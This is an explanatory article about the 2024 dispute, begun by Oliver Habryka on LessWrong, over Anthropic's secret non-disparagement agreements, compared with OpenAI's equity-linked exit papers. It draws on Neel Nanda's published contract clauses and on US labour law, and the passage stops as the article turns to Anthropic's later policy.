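# Oliver Habryka and the 2024 dispute over Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

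## OpenAI's departure agreements and the question about Anthropic

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence that many AI company employees read and post on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a leading AI developer. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, with AI safety as its stated purpose. In mid-2024, weeks after a journalist exposed a harsher practice at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had used secret agreements to stop at least one employee from criticising it. A public dispute followed.

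### The two clauses

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term in which a person promises not to say negative things about a company. It is usually part of a severance agreement (or separation agreement), in which a company offers a departing worker money in exchange for making promises and giving up legal claims. *Laid-off workers are calling out their former employers on social media* (Steinhorn and Scorah, 2023) describes the ordinary bargain as silence in return for a few months' pay. It was written a month after the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers could no longer put such clauses into employees' severance agreements. However, the law behind that ruling doesn't protect managers, and many people keep their promises whether or not a court would enforce them.

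A non-disclosure clause forbids revealing certain information. Most such clauses protect trade secrets, and hardly anyone involved objects to those. But a company can also conceal a non-disparagement agreement by writing a clause that covers the contract itself, so that the signer may not reveal having promised not to disparage the company.

Suppose a job applicant asks three former employees what a company was like. Two liked it and say so. The third was miserable but has signed both clauses, so she changes the subject. The applicant hears only good reports and will probably conclude that there was nothing bad to hear. If she had signed only the first clause, she could have told him that she wasn't free to answer, and he could have taken that into account.

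### An earlier quarrel on LessWrong

Habryka had already argued over this pair of clauses in 2023, when LessWrong's users were debating how Nonlinear had treated its former employees. Nonlinear was a small organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and shares many members with LessWrong. A user, jefftk, remarked that he knew a well-regarded organisation that used non-disparagement agreements. Ruby's *Is the Wave non-disparagement thingy okay* reproduces the next few comments. Habryka asked which organisation it was, and Lincoln Quirk, a founder of the money-transfer company Wave, answered that it was his. Wave gave severance pay to people it fired or laid off only if they agreed not to say bad things about the company. Quirk thought this had prevented some unfair criticism, though the thread was making him wonder about changes.

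Habryka had recommended Wave to people as a place to work, based on an impression that he believed Wave had paid to shape, and he said he felt betrayed. He accepted that a non-disparagement clause could make sense in some circumstances, and he did not object to ordinary confidentiality. But he saw almost no excuse for a non-disparagement clause that former employees also had to keep secret. If someone asks them about Wave, they can't say anything negative, and they can't reply "I cannot answer that" because that would reveal the agreement. Habryka said such people are "basically forced to lie".

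Quirk replied that Habryka was making too much of it. He guessed that about 75% of the larger companies backed by Y Combinator, the start-up investor, had similar severance templates. Habryka answered that being common did not do much to excuse a bad practice. Jefftk, who had signed Wave's agreement himself, said that if asked he would not talk about his time there, which suggests that "forced to lie" goes too far. A former employee called Elizabeth had got Wave to remove the secrecy clause from her agreement, but had never thought to tell Habryka about the non-disparagement promise that remained. Removing the clause therefore did not ensure that he would learn of the promise, though it would have let her answer honestly if he had asked.

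Companies have a reason for the secrecy. As a commenter under Ruby's dialogue pointed out, someone who ominously tells people they have signed a non-disparagement clause can hurt a company's reputation about as much as someone who airs the complaint.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. They had led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's first public statement about leaving was just "I resigned." Outsiders had wondered for months why departing staff said so little. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) recalls in *OpenAI Exodus* that William Saunders, who had left the same team in February, answered "no comment" when asked why.

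On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, share-like units they had already earned and which were often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, confirmed that he had given up the prospect of a very large sum by leaving without signing.

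OpenAI threatened to take back pay that departing employees had already earned, whereas ordinary severance, like Wave's, offered new money for silence. New OpenAI employees signed papers requiring them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or forfeit their units. Few people worried about this requirement because a general release normally just gives up legal claims. The document they received when they left was far longer and contained the lifelong non-disparagement promise and the clause that kept it secret.

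OpenAI backed down in stages over the following week. After Piper's article appeared, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. When Piper asked whether that was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing, and wrote that he hadn't known about it.

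Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May with the documents attached, made that hard to believe. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Those papers gave OpenAI wide power to take equity back or block its sale. In two cases that Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign and pushed back when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his units, but told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that a private company arranges for its shareholders. This came close to the original threat, because there was almost no other way to sell OpenAI units. But it meant that Altman's statement was still technically true when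 he said the company had never clawed anything back.

The same day, OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed. It messaged former employees on 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and also promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed.

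Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), doubted that the release bound OpenAI, since the parties had signed no new contract, and he pointed out that the company still controlled the tender offers. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who runs research at the AI evaluation group METR, made a similar point, saying that her agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides and that she had received an email.

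### Counting the silent

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many people had made the promise, because those who had were not allowed to say so. On 30 May, the LessWrong user aysja (2024) estimated in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that over 500 people might have signed. Only 3 had publicly reported being released from the agreement, a number aysja later raised to 5.

Both numbers are less reliable than they look. The figure of 500 is based on an incomplete list of former staff and assumes that most of them gave in to the pressure to sign. The post singled out nine people who had gone on to prominent jobs in AI policy or safety evaluation, and three of them (Geoffrey Irving, Chris Painter and Remco Zwetsloot) then reported that they had never signed. The figure of 5 includes only releases that were announced. Piper commented that around half a dozen former employees she had spoken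 to before the release had all told her afterwards that OpenAI had freed them from their agreements. She added that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but could get a release by asking.

A former employee from OpenAI's early non-profit days commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had received the release email and wanted to say so publicly. They then noticed that the company had lifted the promise not to criticise it but apparently not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they had to write back and ask permission to mention the release.

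Aysja asked former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company to say so, reasoning that each statement would make the silence of the others more noticeable. The idea was borrowed from the "warrant canary", a sentence some internet companies publish stating that they have never received a secret government order for customer data. If an order comes, they delete the sentence, and readers can infer that one has arrived.

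GarrettBaker's prediction market on the same nine people, *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence are NOT*, had settled in favour of only Irving, Barnes and Painter when its deadline passed at the end of 2024. Zwetsloot was among the six left over, even though he had told aysja that he never signed, so an unsettled name is weak evidence either way.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements himself until shortly before, thought *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* misread the contract. Aysja had written in the post that signers could not take any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, which would include a good deal of ordinary regulation. Aysja based this on a "non-interference" provision, which Hilton argued OpenAI meant only to stop people from stealing its business relationships. On 1 June aysja added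 Hilton's objection to the post and did not concede it, but was not very confident that he was wrong.

The wording supports Hilton. The signer agrees not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with its employees, founders, suppliers, vendors and investors, which is roughly what a lawyer would list to prevent poaching. A separate sentence covers disparaging statements. That sentence had caused the outcry, and Hilton did not defend it. He called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely and in secret.

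Hilton and his critics disagreed mainly about how the promise had affected people's behaviour. Hilton doubted that it had much constrained those in policy jobs, who seldom have cause to disparage a company anyway, and he wanted evidence that it had affected someone's decisions before calling it a breach of trust. His critics replied that such evidence could hardly exist, because outsiders can't distinguish a person who is keeping a secret promise from one who has no complaints. Barnes, who had signed, gives Hilton some support, though hers is only one account. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she thought other things did more to keep researchers quiet, including ordinary confidentiality, the informal ways in which a company can make life harder for critics and their friends, and the wish to be seen as a neutral expert.

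### Anthropic's founders, and Anthropic itself

OpenAI's release did not apply where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the person leaving. An ordinary employee with a week to sign could not expect to get such a promise, so readers took the exception to mean senior people who had negotiated their exits. Anthropic's founders were the obvious candidates. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the phrase referred to them and perhaps a handful of others. Mowshowitz considered it plausible that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a mutual agreement. Piper, who had the best sources of the three, named Sutskever as someone with a mutual agreement and said only that Anthropic's leaders "likely" had them too.

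Some LessWrong users suspected that Anthropic's founders were still bound by a promise not to criticise OpenAI, their largest competitor. They thought this would explain why the founders had said so little about their reasons for leaving. Such a promise would cover only what the founders could say about OpenAI, and would not show whether Anthropic asked its own departing staff for a similar one.

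Before Habryka made his claim, people were already asking whether Anthropic used non-disparagement agreements. In LessWrong's spring 2024 open thread, a page for miscellaneous discussion, users wondered whether Paul Christiano was under an agreement with OpenAI "or other AI companies". Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. One user asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic or Google DeepMind definitely did not use non-disparagement agreements. If there was, the discussion could be limited to OpenAI's former staff.

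In *OpenAI Fallout*, posted on 28 May, Mowshowitz described a conversation with someone who drafts employment agreements for a living and had contacted him to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard. This person said that people who receive equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and that it would be surprising if Anthropic did not require one too. The remark about Anthropic was a guess based on industry practice, and the person claimed no inside knowledge of the company. They did object to OpenAI's seven-day deadline and to its stretching a "release of claims" into a secret, lifelong ban on criticism.

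## Habryka's claim and Anthropic's answers in the summer of 2024

Habryka posted his claim at the turn of June and July 2024, about six weeks after Piper's first article on OpenAI. It appeared on his LessWrong "shortform", a page for notes too brief for an article. Citing private information that he couldn't share, he said he was confident that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements like OpenAI's, with non-disclosure agreements covering them. In plainer terms, he said, Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise.

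Habryka said he wasn't aware of Anthropic threatening anyone's vested equity or doing anything similar, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. This fits his earlier argument about Wave, since outsiders don't hear the criticism whether a company prevents it by offering new money or by making a threat.

Habryka wrote that Anthropic had "asked" and "offered", which leaves open whether anyone accepted, and he quoted no contract. The part about hurting Anthropic's business most needed the actual wording as evidence, because it resembles aysja's interpretation of the OpenAI papers in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a reading Hilton had disputed a month earlier.

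Habryka's first version, which Mowshowitz copied into his weekly newsletter, *AI #71* (2024), was also loosely worded. Its opening sentence described Anthropic asking "employees" to sign non-disparagement agreements, without specifying how many. A full-time Anthropic employee took this to mean all employees and was confused, having just reread their own contract and found no such agreement. Habryka replied that he had meant at least one employee throughout. Readers urged him to fix the post, and he inserted "at least some".

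### Staff who had signed nothing

Someone then asked whether anyone from Anthropic would explicitly deny being under such an agreement. Ivan, a former employee who had left in June 2023, said he was not. Another user pointed out that Kokotajlo wasn't under one either, having refused to sign OpenAI's. Ivan added that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement, or any incentive to sign one. His answer shows that the practice wasn't universal, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #71*. Mowshowitz added that nobody outside the company knew how common it was.

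The account of the employee who had reread their contract was weaker evidence, because OpenAI's staff had found the non-disparagement clause only in their exit papers, and the same could be true at Anthropic. In another comment, a current employee said that Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement and that they would refuse to sign one they had to keep secret. But this employee had not yet gone through the exit process either.

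### The private source

Readers could not check Habryka's evidence, so they asked him about it. One asked for his best guess at how many times Anthropic had done this. He declined because the answer would leak too much confidential information, and warned that he would hesitate to answer detailed questions in general. Another asked whether he was talking about current or former employees. He said he meant both, and was being deliberately broad to protect his sources' anonymity. He referred to "sources" in the plural and later mentioned agreements he had seen, so he was apparently relying on more than a single rumour.

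One user disliked Anthropic's work but worried that someone might have signed a contract promising secrecy and then told Habryka anonymously. The user valued people being able to trust each other's promises to keep secrets, and wanted to preserve that norm even when the secret was Anthropic's. They asked Habryka to confirm or deny that his source had been under a contract not to tell him.

Habryka would not say, and gave "glomarization" as a reason. The word comes from the CIA's practice of neither confirming nor denying that it holds a record. The practice works only if a person gives the same non-answer whatever the truth is. If Habryka said "no" whenever the answer was no, a refusal would mean "yes". His refusal is therefore not evidence that anyone broke a contract. The source might have turned down the money and never signed, or might have seen the paperwork in some other way.

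Another commenter, who had no inside knowledge, called the question reasonable and partly defended the source. If the user's guess was right, the commenter argued, Anthropic had turned out not to mind, because it lifted the agreement as soon as it became aware of it. The commenter still saw some value in keeping every agreement regardless of context, but thought it made a moral difference if the person breaking a secret promise could accurately predict that the other side would withdraw the demand on finding out.

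This defence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic was a party to its own contracts, so at most its leaders may not have known what was in them. The release the commenter had in mind also came after the subject was public, when holding a former employee to a secret promise would have been embarrassing. A source deciding earlier whether to talk could not have counted on being released. And someone who expected Anthropic to agree could have asked for a release first.

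### Anthropic's first answer

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied under Habryka's post by 4 July. LessWrong collects his side of the exchange in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. His account was new and unverified, so a reader linked to a 4 July tweet by Jack Clark, another founder, confirming that the comment was Anthropic's official position. *AI #71*, posted on LessWrong on 5 July, includes Habryka's claim but no reply from the company.

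McCandlish first wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, and that nobody had ever risked losing their vested equity by criticising the company. Nobody on the thread contradicted this, but Habryka had not accused Anthropic of tying the agreements to equity.

McCandlish then said that Anthropic had included "standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements", and also in some employment contracts outside the United States. In one respect he admitted more than Habryka had alleged, because he described a default and Habryka had vouched for at least one case. However, he was talking about the promise not to criticise, and Habryka's complaint was largely about the secrecy around that promise.

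Anthropic said it had since recognised that this routine use, "even in these narrow cases", conflicted with its mission, and that since 1 June it had been reviewing its standard agreements to remove the terms. That date is fifteen days after Piper's article and about a month before Habryka's post. The company is the only source for the date, but if it is right, Habryka did not cause the change to the standard agreements. The public admission came after his post, as did McCandlish's two assurances to people who had already signed, whom new templates would not have helped.

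One of these assurances was that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic "is free to state that fact". He added that the company regretted that some previous agreements "were unclear on this point". The other was that if anyone who had signed wanted to raise safety concerns about Anthropic, the company would welcome the feedback and not enforce the agreement.

The rest of the comment presented the change as one of several departures from ordinary corporate practice. McCandlish mentioned the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, and an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy on catastrophic risks. When a reader asked how the line worked, an Anthropic employee said that a two-page internal policy linked to an outside platform, which people could also reach from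 a private device or after leaving the company. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was McCandlish. Anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. A reader objected that this would be awkward for anyone complaining about the chief executive, and the employee agreed to suggest adding another board member as a contact.

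McCandlish had also asked readers to keep pressing Anthropic. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments closely, responded with a list of other things the company should clarify, starting with whether it still had a policy against advancing the frontier of AI. Another user thought company staff should be able to discuss one topic without having to answer for everything else, but granted that McCandlish had more or less invited the list.

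### What the first answer left out

Aysja observed that McCandlish seemed to reply to Habryka without addressing either of his main points, the secrecy and the money. Aysja also asked whether non-disclosure clauses had covered these agreements, whether Anthropic had asked everyone who left to sign or only some people, and, if only some, how it had chosen them.

Habryka was puzzled by the phrase "narrow cases", because a term included in every severance agreement by default sounded to him like the opposite of narrow. A user called Robert replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they fire or lay off, and that Ivan's account showed that some people had left without an offer. Habryka conceded that this would make the statement "substantially more accurate". He then asked McCandlish whether Anthropic had also offered severance agreements to people who left voluntarily, and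 on what conditions. McCandlish did not reply, though the answer matters for judging the size of the problem. If only dismissed staff received the agreements, then people who resigned over a disagreement about safety, whose views outsiders would most want to hear, were probably free to speak.

Another user asked why Anthropic had waited, arguing that it should have revealed its use of these agreements when the news about OpenAI broke, not after Habryka had built up momentum for scrutiny. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic had seen the problem by 1 June and spent about a month revising its paperwork without telling the public. People on LessWrong were counting silent OpenAI employees in those same weeks, and they would have learned something about Anthropic's former staff too from a statement by Anthropic. The delay may have had an ordinary reason, such as lawyers still working through the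 contracts, but McCandlish gave none.

After the assurance about safety, Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models and had once worked at Anthropic, asked whether the company would still enforce existing agreements on everything else. He found that surprising, because he thought that if it was wrong to ask future employees for the promise, Anthropic should free past employees from it too. Mowshowitz was less critical in the next issue of his newsletter, *AI #72*. He thought it reasonably normal to ask fired employees for such a promise in return for severance, provided that they could disclose it and that safety was an exception. But he worried that if Anthropic was angry with someone, it might decide that their criticism wasn't about safety. McCandlish had not defined a safety concern or said who would decide whether a criticism was one.

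### "Unclear on this point"

The fiercest argument was over the remark in brackets. Habryka quoted it and wrote, "This seems as far as I can tell a straightforward lie?" He said he was very confident that the agreements Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign were unambiguous and very clearly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. He asked McCandlish what he had meant.

The sentence can be read in two ways, depending on how one takes the words "is free". McCandlish may have been describing a right that signers had always had, which some badly drafted contracts had obscured. Habryka read it this way, and on this reading the sentence implies that no agreement had plainly required secrecy. Or McCandlish may have been giving permission at that moment, using "unclear" as a soft way of admitting that some contracts had said the opposite. One commenter preferred the second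 reading, saying that "unclear" meant what Habryka thought it meant, that a spokesperson who put it that way was not lying, and that Habryka had already won. Someone disagreed in a reply and offered to bet on how a randomly chosen reader would understand the sentence.

In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirmed that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there, and that he had received a cash payment as part of the deal. He had asked Anthropic for a release after the thread began, and it had released him from both the non-disparagement and secrecy terms. He told Habryka and McCandlish that the agreement had been "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, and that he saw no way he could be misinterpreting it. He later added that it wouldn't massively surprise him if McCandlish hadn't known about the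 agreement.

Nanda's testimony settles the factual part of the dispute in Habryka's favour, because at least one agreement was clear. Nanda did not think he was the person Habryka had referred to, and if he was right, Anthropic had made the offer to at least two people. He had no clear evidence that it had happened to anyone else, but noted that this was not strong evidence that it hadn't.

A lie also requires that the speaker knows better, and nobody showed that McCandlish did. His sentence may also have been literally true, if some other agreements really were unclear, but it was still misleading. Readers would expect a company apologising for its secrecy terms to mention any contracts that imposed secrecy outright, so anyone relying only on McCandlish's comment would have concluded that there were none. Nanda's suggestion that McCandlish didn't know is a better excuse for him than for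 Anthropic, which had adopted the comment as its official position after spending a month reviewing its standard agreements. But a review of current templates might have missed one person's contract from two years earlier.

### The second answer

McCandlish wrote in one more comment, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." The company was saying that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so, even if a non-disclosure clause had previously prevented it. He said Anthropic would keep to its own obligations, for instance under mutual agreements, and that anyone with concerns about an agreement should email its human resources department.

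This improved on the first answer because the word "now" made it a new permission, and it explicitly covered people whose contracts had forbidden them to speak. But it was still a comment on a forum, so a cautious signer could have doubted that it was binding, as Barnes had doubted OpenAI's email. It also let people say only that they had signed. For criticism that wasn't about safety, they needed an individual release. After getting his, Nanda wrote that Anthropic's position on other employees "remains unclear", though he took his release as a good sign.

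Habryka felt that McCandlish had not answered him. McCandlish had said he was not claiming that Anthropic had never asked employees to sign confidential non-disparagement agreements, but he had not said that it had. Habryka asked directly whether Anthropic could confirm that it had asked at least some employees to sign them. He thought the first comment had strongly implied otherwise, and he wanted the correction "on the record".

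McCandlish never provided what Habryka had requested. His LessWrong page lists only the two comments, the second of which prompted the request. By then there was little doubt that such agreements existed, since Anthropic had just released Nanda from one. Nanda encouraged others in his position to write to the company's human resources and legal departments, as he had, but said he couldn't guarantee that it would release everyone.

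## The contract that was published and how serious the practice was

When someone asked Nanda for the terms of his agreement, he added its two main clauses to his LessWrong post. No other wording from an Anthropic separation agreement became public during the dispute, so these clauses are the best check on Habryka's allegations.

### What Nanda signed

Nanda had no equity for Anthropic to threaten when he left in mid-2022, and he could have refused its cash without losing any earlier pay. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes for him. It recommended the lawyer he used, but would have paid for one he chose himself.

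Nanda thought few companies would do this and gave Anthropic credit for it, but it may be more common than he believed. The contract cites British law, under which employees generally can't sign away their statutory employment claims without independent advice. Employers often contribute to the cost of that advice. But the contract calls Nanda "the Consultant", so the rule may not have applied to him.

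In the non-disparagement clause, each party promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. Nanda's promise also covered Anthropic's directors, officers and employees. Because of the "or", a true remark could break the promise if it was disparaging. The agreement was mutual, but a researcher's opinion of Anthropic is far more useful to outsiders than the company's opinion of the researcher.

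Under the clause's exceptions, either side could report a crime to the police or a regulatory breach to a regulator, and could take part in an investigation. Nanda could also make a "protected disclosure" under the Employment Rights Act 1996, which contains Britain's main whistleblowing rules. These protect workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to someone's health, usually to the employer or an official body. The Act already overrides contract terms that forbid such reports, so Anthropic gave up little by including this exception. The exceptions would have helped someone with evidence of lawbreaking, but probably not someone who wanted to write a blog post arguing that Anthropic was making the race to build powerful AI worse.

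The non-disclosure clause required both sides to keep the agreement's terms and existence confidential. It also barred Nanda from discussing the circumstances that led to his departure. He had negotiated two limited exceptions, which he preferred not to publish and didn't think changed anything important. Both clauses also allowed for a farewell letter he had written to Anthropic's staff.

After Anthropic released him from both clauses in 2024, Nanda mostly praised the company. He disliked concealed non-disparagement agreements in general, but he thought Anthropic was probably trying to do what was best for the world. He said he would seriously consider going back in the right circumstances, and he had recommended its safety jobs to several friends. His biggest criticism was that Anthropic seemed willing to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and so worsen the race between companies, without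 clearly explaining its position in public. In a comment on Habryka's post, he added that he didn't think Anthropic had acted that badly.

Nanda was no longer bound by the agreement when he wrote this, which makes his praise more credible, although someone who might want to return has a reason to be kind. His post also gives a small example of what such a contract can keep people from saying. For two years he was free to praise Anthropic, but sharing his criticism about the race might have broken the agreement. He said he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered refusing to sign, though he wasn't sure what he would do if he had the choice again.

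### How it compares with OpenAI's terms

| | OpenAI's exit papers | Nanda's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | Vested equity, often worth millions of dollars | A new cash payment |
| Breadth | Criticism of the company, plus separate terms on business relationships, competing and soliciting | Disparaging or untrue remarks about the company or its people, with a matching promise from Anthropic |
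| Duration | Lifelong | No end date in the published clauses |
| Secrecy | The terms and the payment, and by Piper's account the agreement's existence | The terms, the existence and the circumstances of leaving |
| Exceptions | None in Piper's summary | Whistleblowing, reports to police and regulators, investigations |

People lost much more by refusing OpenAI's agreement than by refusing Anthropic's. OpenAI had also pushed back when some people asked for more time to find a lawyer, whereas Anthropic paid for Nanda's lawyer.

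Anthropic's agreement was no better than OpenAI's on secrecy. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause that required people leaving OpenAI to keep "the terms and monetary settlement amount" confidential "now and forever". That covered the promise not to criticise OpenAI, which was one of the terms. The clause in Nanda's agreement with Anthropic went further and explicitly made the agreement's existence confidential, so McCandlish could not fairly call it "unclear".

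The comparison of exceptions is the least certain. Piper's summary of the OpenAI agreement, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2024), mentions no exception for whistleblowers, but it is only a few sentences long and could easily have left one out.

Nanda's contract matches Habryka's paraphrase on criticism and secrecy, but it doesn't include the promise he described not to hurt Anthropic's business. A former employee who testified in favour of a law that would cost Anthropic a lot of money, without saying anything rude about the company, would have broken that promise but not Nanda's contract.

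This doesn't show that Habryka was wrong, because Nanda thought Habryka had been referring to someone else. Nanda's contract was British and partly negotiated, and Anthropic's American staff may have signed something different. A startup founder in the thread posted a clause from his law firm's severance template, which forbids false or derogatory statements about the company's "business affairs and financial condition". If Anthropic used similar wording in the United States, Habryka's paraphrase would be more accurate but still too broad, since even that template allows true and neutral statements that cost the company money.

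### The case that this was normal

The founder had posted the template to defend Anthropic. He had received two severance templates for his startup, one from a leading Silicon Valley investor and the other from a leading law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause. The top three results when he searched for a template online also contained both. He estimated that 70–80% of startups would have a non-disparagement clause and 80–90% a confidentiality clause, but he got those percentages by asking Claude, Anthropic's model, rather than from a survey, so they deserve very little weight.

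He explains more usefully why companies want the clauses. People who lose their jobs often don't fully know why, he argued, and the company can't always tell them, because a full explanation may expose it to lawsuits or reveal confidential details about other staff. If a former employee then complains in public, the company can't easily answer. The confidentiality clause is mainly about money, since a company doesn't want every departing employee to demand the best deal anyone else got. An employee who finds the terms unacceptable can refuse them and give up a few weeks' or months' salary that they hadn't yet earned.

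Other evidence supports him on how common the clauses are, though it doesn't give a percentage. During the earlier argument about Wave, Lincoln Quirk looked through Y Combinator's internal forum and found a post about the templates of the major Silicon Valley law firms. According to the post, the firms usually put non-disparagement in the severance agreement and leave it out of the contract people sign on joining, where it would be a red flag. That makes Anthropic's severance terms look ordinary. Its use of such terms in some employment contracts outside the United States, which McCandlish had also admitted, looks less ordinary, though the post was about American firms. The templates also show only what lawyers propose, and some people negotiate changes before they sign.

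The founder's template was also milder than Nanda's contract. It barred disparagement only to particular audiences, such as the media, customers and current or former employees, whereas Nanda could not disparage Anthropic to anyone. Its confidentiality clause covered the "terms and contents" of the agreement but did not mention its existence. A commenter under Ruby's dialogue quoted another template that limited confidentiality to two years, which is milder still. So it was normal for a company to ask for secrecy, but Nanda's version was at the strict end.

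### American law

Common clauses can still be unlawful. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the main law on workers' right to organise, ruled against broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses in *McLaren Macomb*. It objected that they required employees to give up their legal right to discuss working conditions and act together to improve them. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) notes that the ruling cast doubt on many commonly used clauses, which is further evidence that they were common.

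The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that an employer breaks the rule by offering an overbroad clause, even if the employee never signs it and the employer never enforces it. The rule covers non-union workplaces but excludes supervisors, and the right behind it concerns matters such as pay, harassment and safety at work. That right doesn't obviously cover an opinion about whether a company is building dangerous AI systems.

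The rule doesn't apply to Nanda's contract, which was British and older than the ruling, but it may apply to Anthropic's American severance agreements. By McCandlish's account, the company was still including non-disparagement terms by default until June 2024, more than a year after *McLaren Macomb*. If those terms were broad, and Anthropic offered them to American staff who weren't supervisors, it probably broke the rule each time. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did without seeing the wording.

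The rule may not last. According to the law firm Fredrikson, a federal appeals court avoided deciding whether the Board's standard was correct, so the standard remained binding. The Board applied it again in April 2026. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) explains that, by tradition, the Board overturns a precedent only with a three-member majority, which it didn't have.

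That changed in August, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported. In the same month, the Board's chief prosecutor, Crystal Carey, announced that she had asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a pending case. The new majority first used its power in September, in a decision that made it easier for employers to discipline staff who lose their temper during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *McLaren Macomb* was still in force then.

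### Replies to the defence

Habryka considered the secrecy much more insidious than the non-disparagement promise itself, and the founder's explanation does little to justify it. A company that wants to hide how much it pays people to leave can keep the amount confidential and still let them say they have promised not to criticise it. The founder himself thought an employee could have got this change by asking, as a very minor point in the negotiation. Another commenter suggested a narrower agreement, under which someone who has lost their job promises not to complain about the dismissal but may disclose the agreement and can still criticise the company's public actions years later.

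Employees' freedom to decline is a better argument for these agreements when a company offers new money than when it threatens to take away money they have already earned. But people who have just lost a job are often short of money and time. Elizabeth, the former Wave employee, said she could push for changes to her agreement partly because she could afford to lose the severance pay. She believed that some of her colleagues couldn't wait even a few days. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the deal benefits the company and the employee but harms people outside it, such as future job applicants. Those people never agreed to it, so the employee's consent does not answer their complaint.

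A participant in Ruby's dialogue drew a useful distinction between how bad a practice is and how much blame a company deserves for it. A concealed promise misleads a job applicant just as much if every other company uses one, but a company may be more likely to adopt a clause without thinking if it is common. The first company to let its former staff speak may also look worse than competitors whose critics are silent.

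This excuse was weak coming from Anthropic, which had invited people to hold it to a higher standard. In his original post, Habryka objected that the company advertised itself as accountable to its employees, who can hardly hold it to account if they have sold their right to criticise it. McCandlish more or less agreed, writing that "standard corporate best practices won't cut it" in AI development.

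The user kave proposed a way to judge how much blame Anthropic deserved. If a lawyer had put the clauses into a first draft unprompted, and no employee had ever objected, kave would think somewhat less badly of the company but still expect it to catch such mistakes. It would be quite bad, in kave's view, if Anthropic's leaders had asked for the clauses, chosen their form, or insisted on keeping one when a departing employee wanted it removed.

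Nanda's case doesn't settle this, because he never asked Anthropic to drop the secret non-disparagement promise. But someone acting for Anthropic considered his requests and agreed to two exceptions, so the secrecy clause was not just untouched boilerplate. A lack of objections would prove little. Elizabeth thought she was very unusual in being willing to read the paperwork, push back and give up the money.

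In a long 2025 post attacking the conduct of Anthropic's leaders, Mikhail Samin wrote that at least one employee had tried to push back on the non-disparagement agreement and that the company had rejected the request. He didn't name his source or give a date or any contract wording. He also didn't say whether the employee wanted to remove the non-disparagement promise or only the requirement to keep it secret, or whether the refusal came from Anthropic's leaders or from a lawyer following instructions. If he is right, at least one person at the company had a reason to think about the clause and chose to keep it, which is much harder to excuse than using a template nobody had read. But so far this is one anonymous account, relayed by a critic, and kave's test depends on who made the decision.

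## Anthropic's later policy and Habryka's trust in the company

Anthropic made its July 2024 promises in forum comments. It made a more formal promise on 15 October, when it published a rewritten version of its policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mostly covers testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft and misuse, but its list of internal governance measures includes two sentences on employee agreements.

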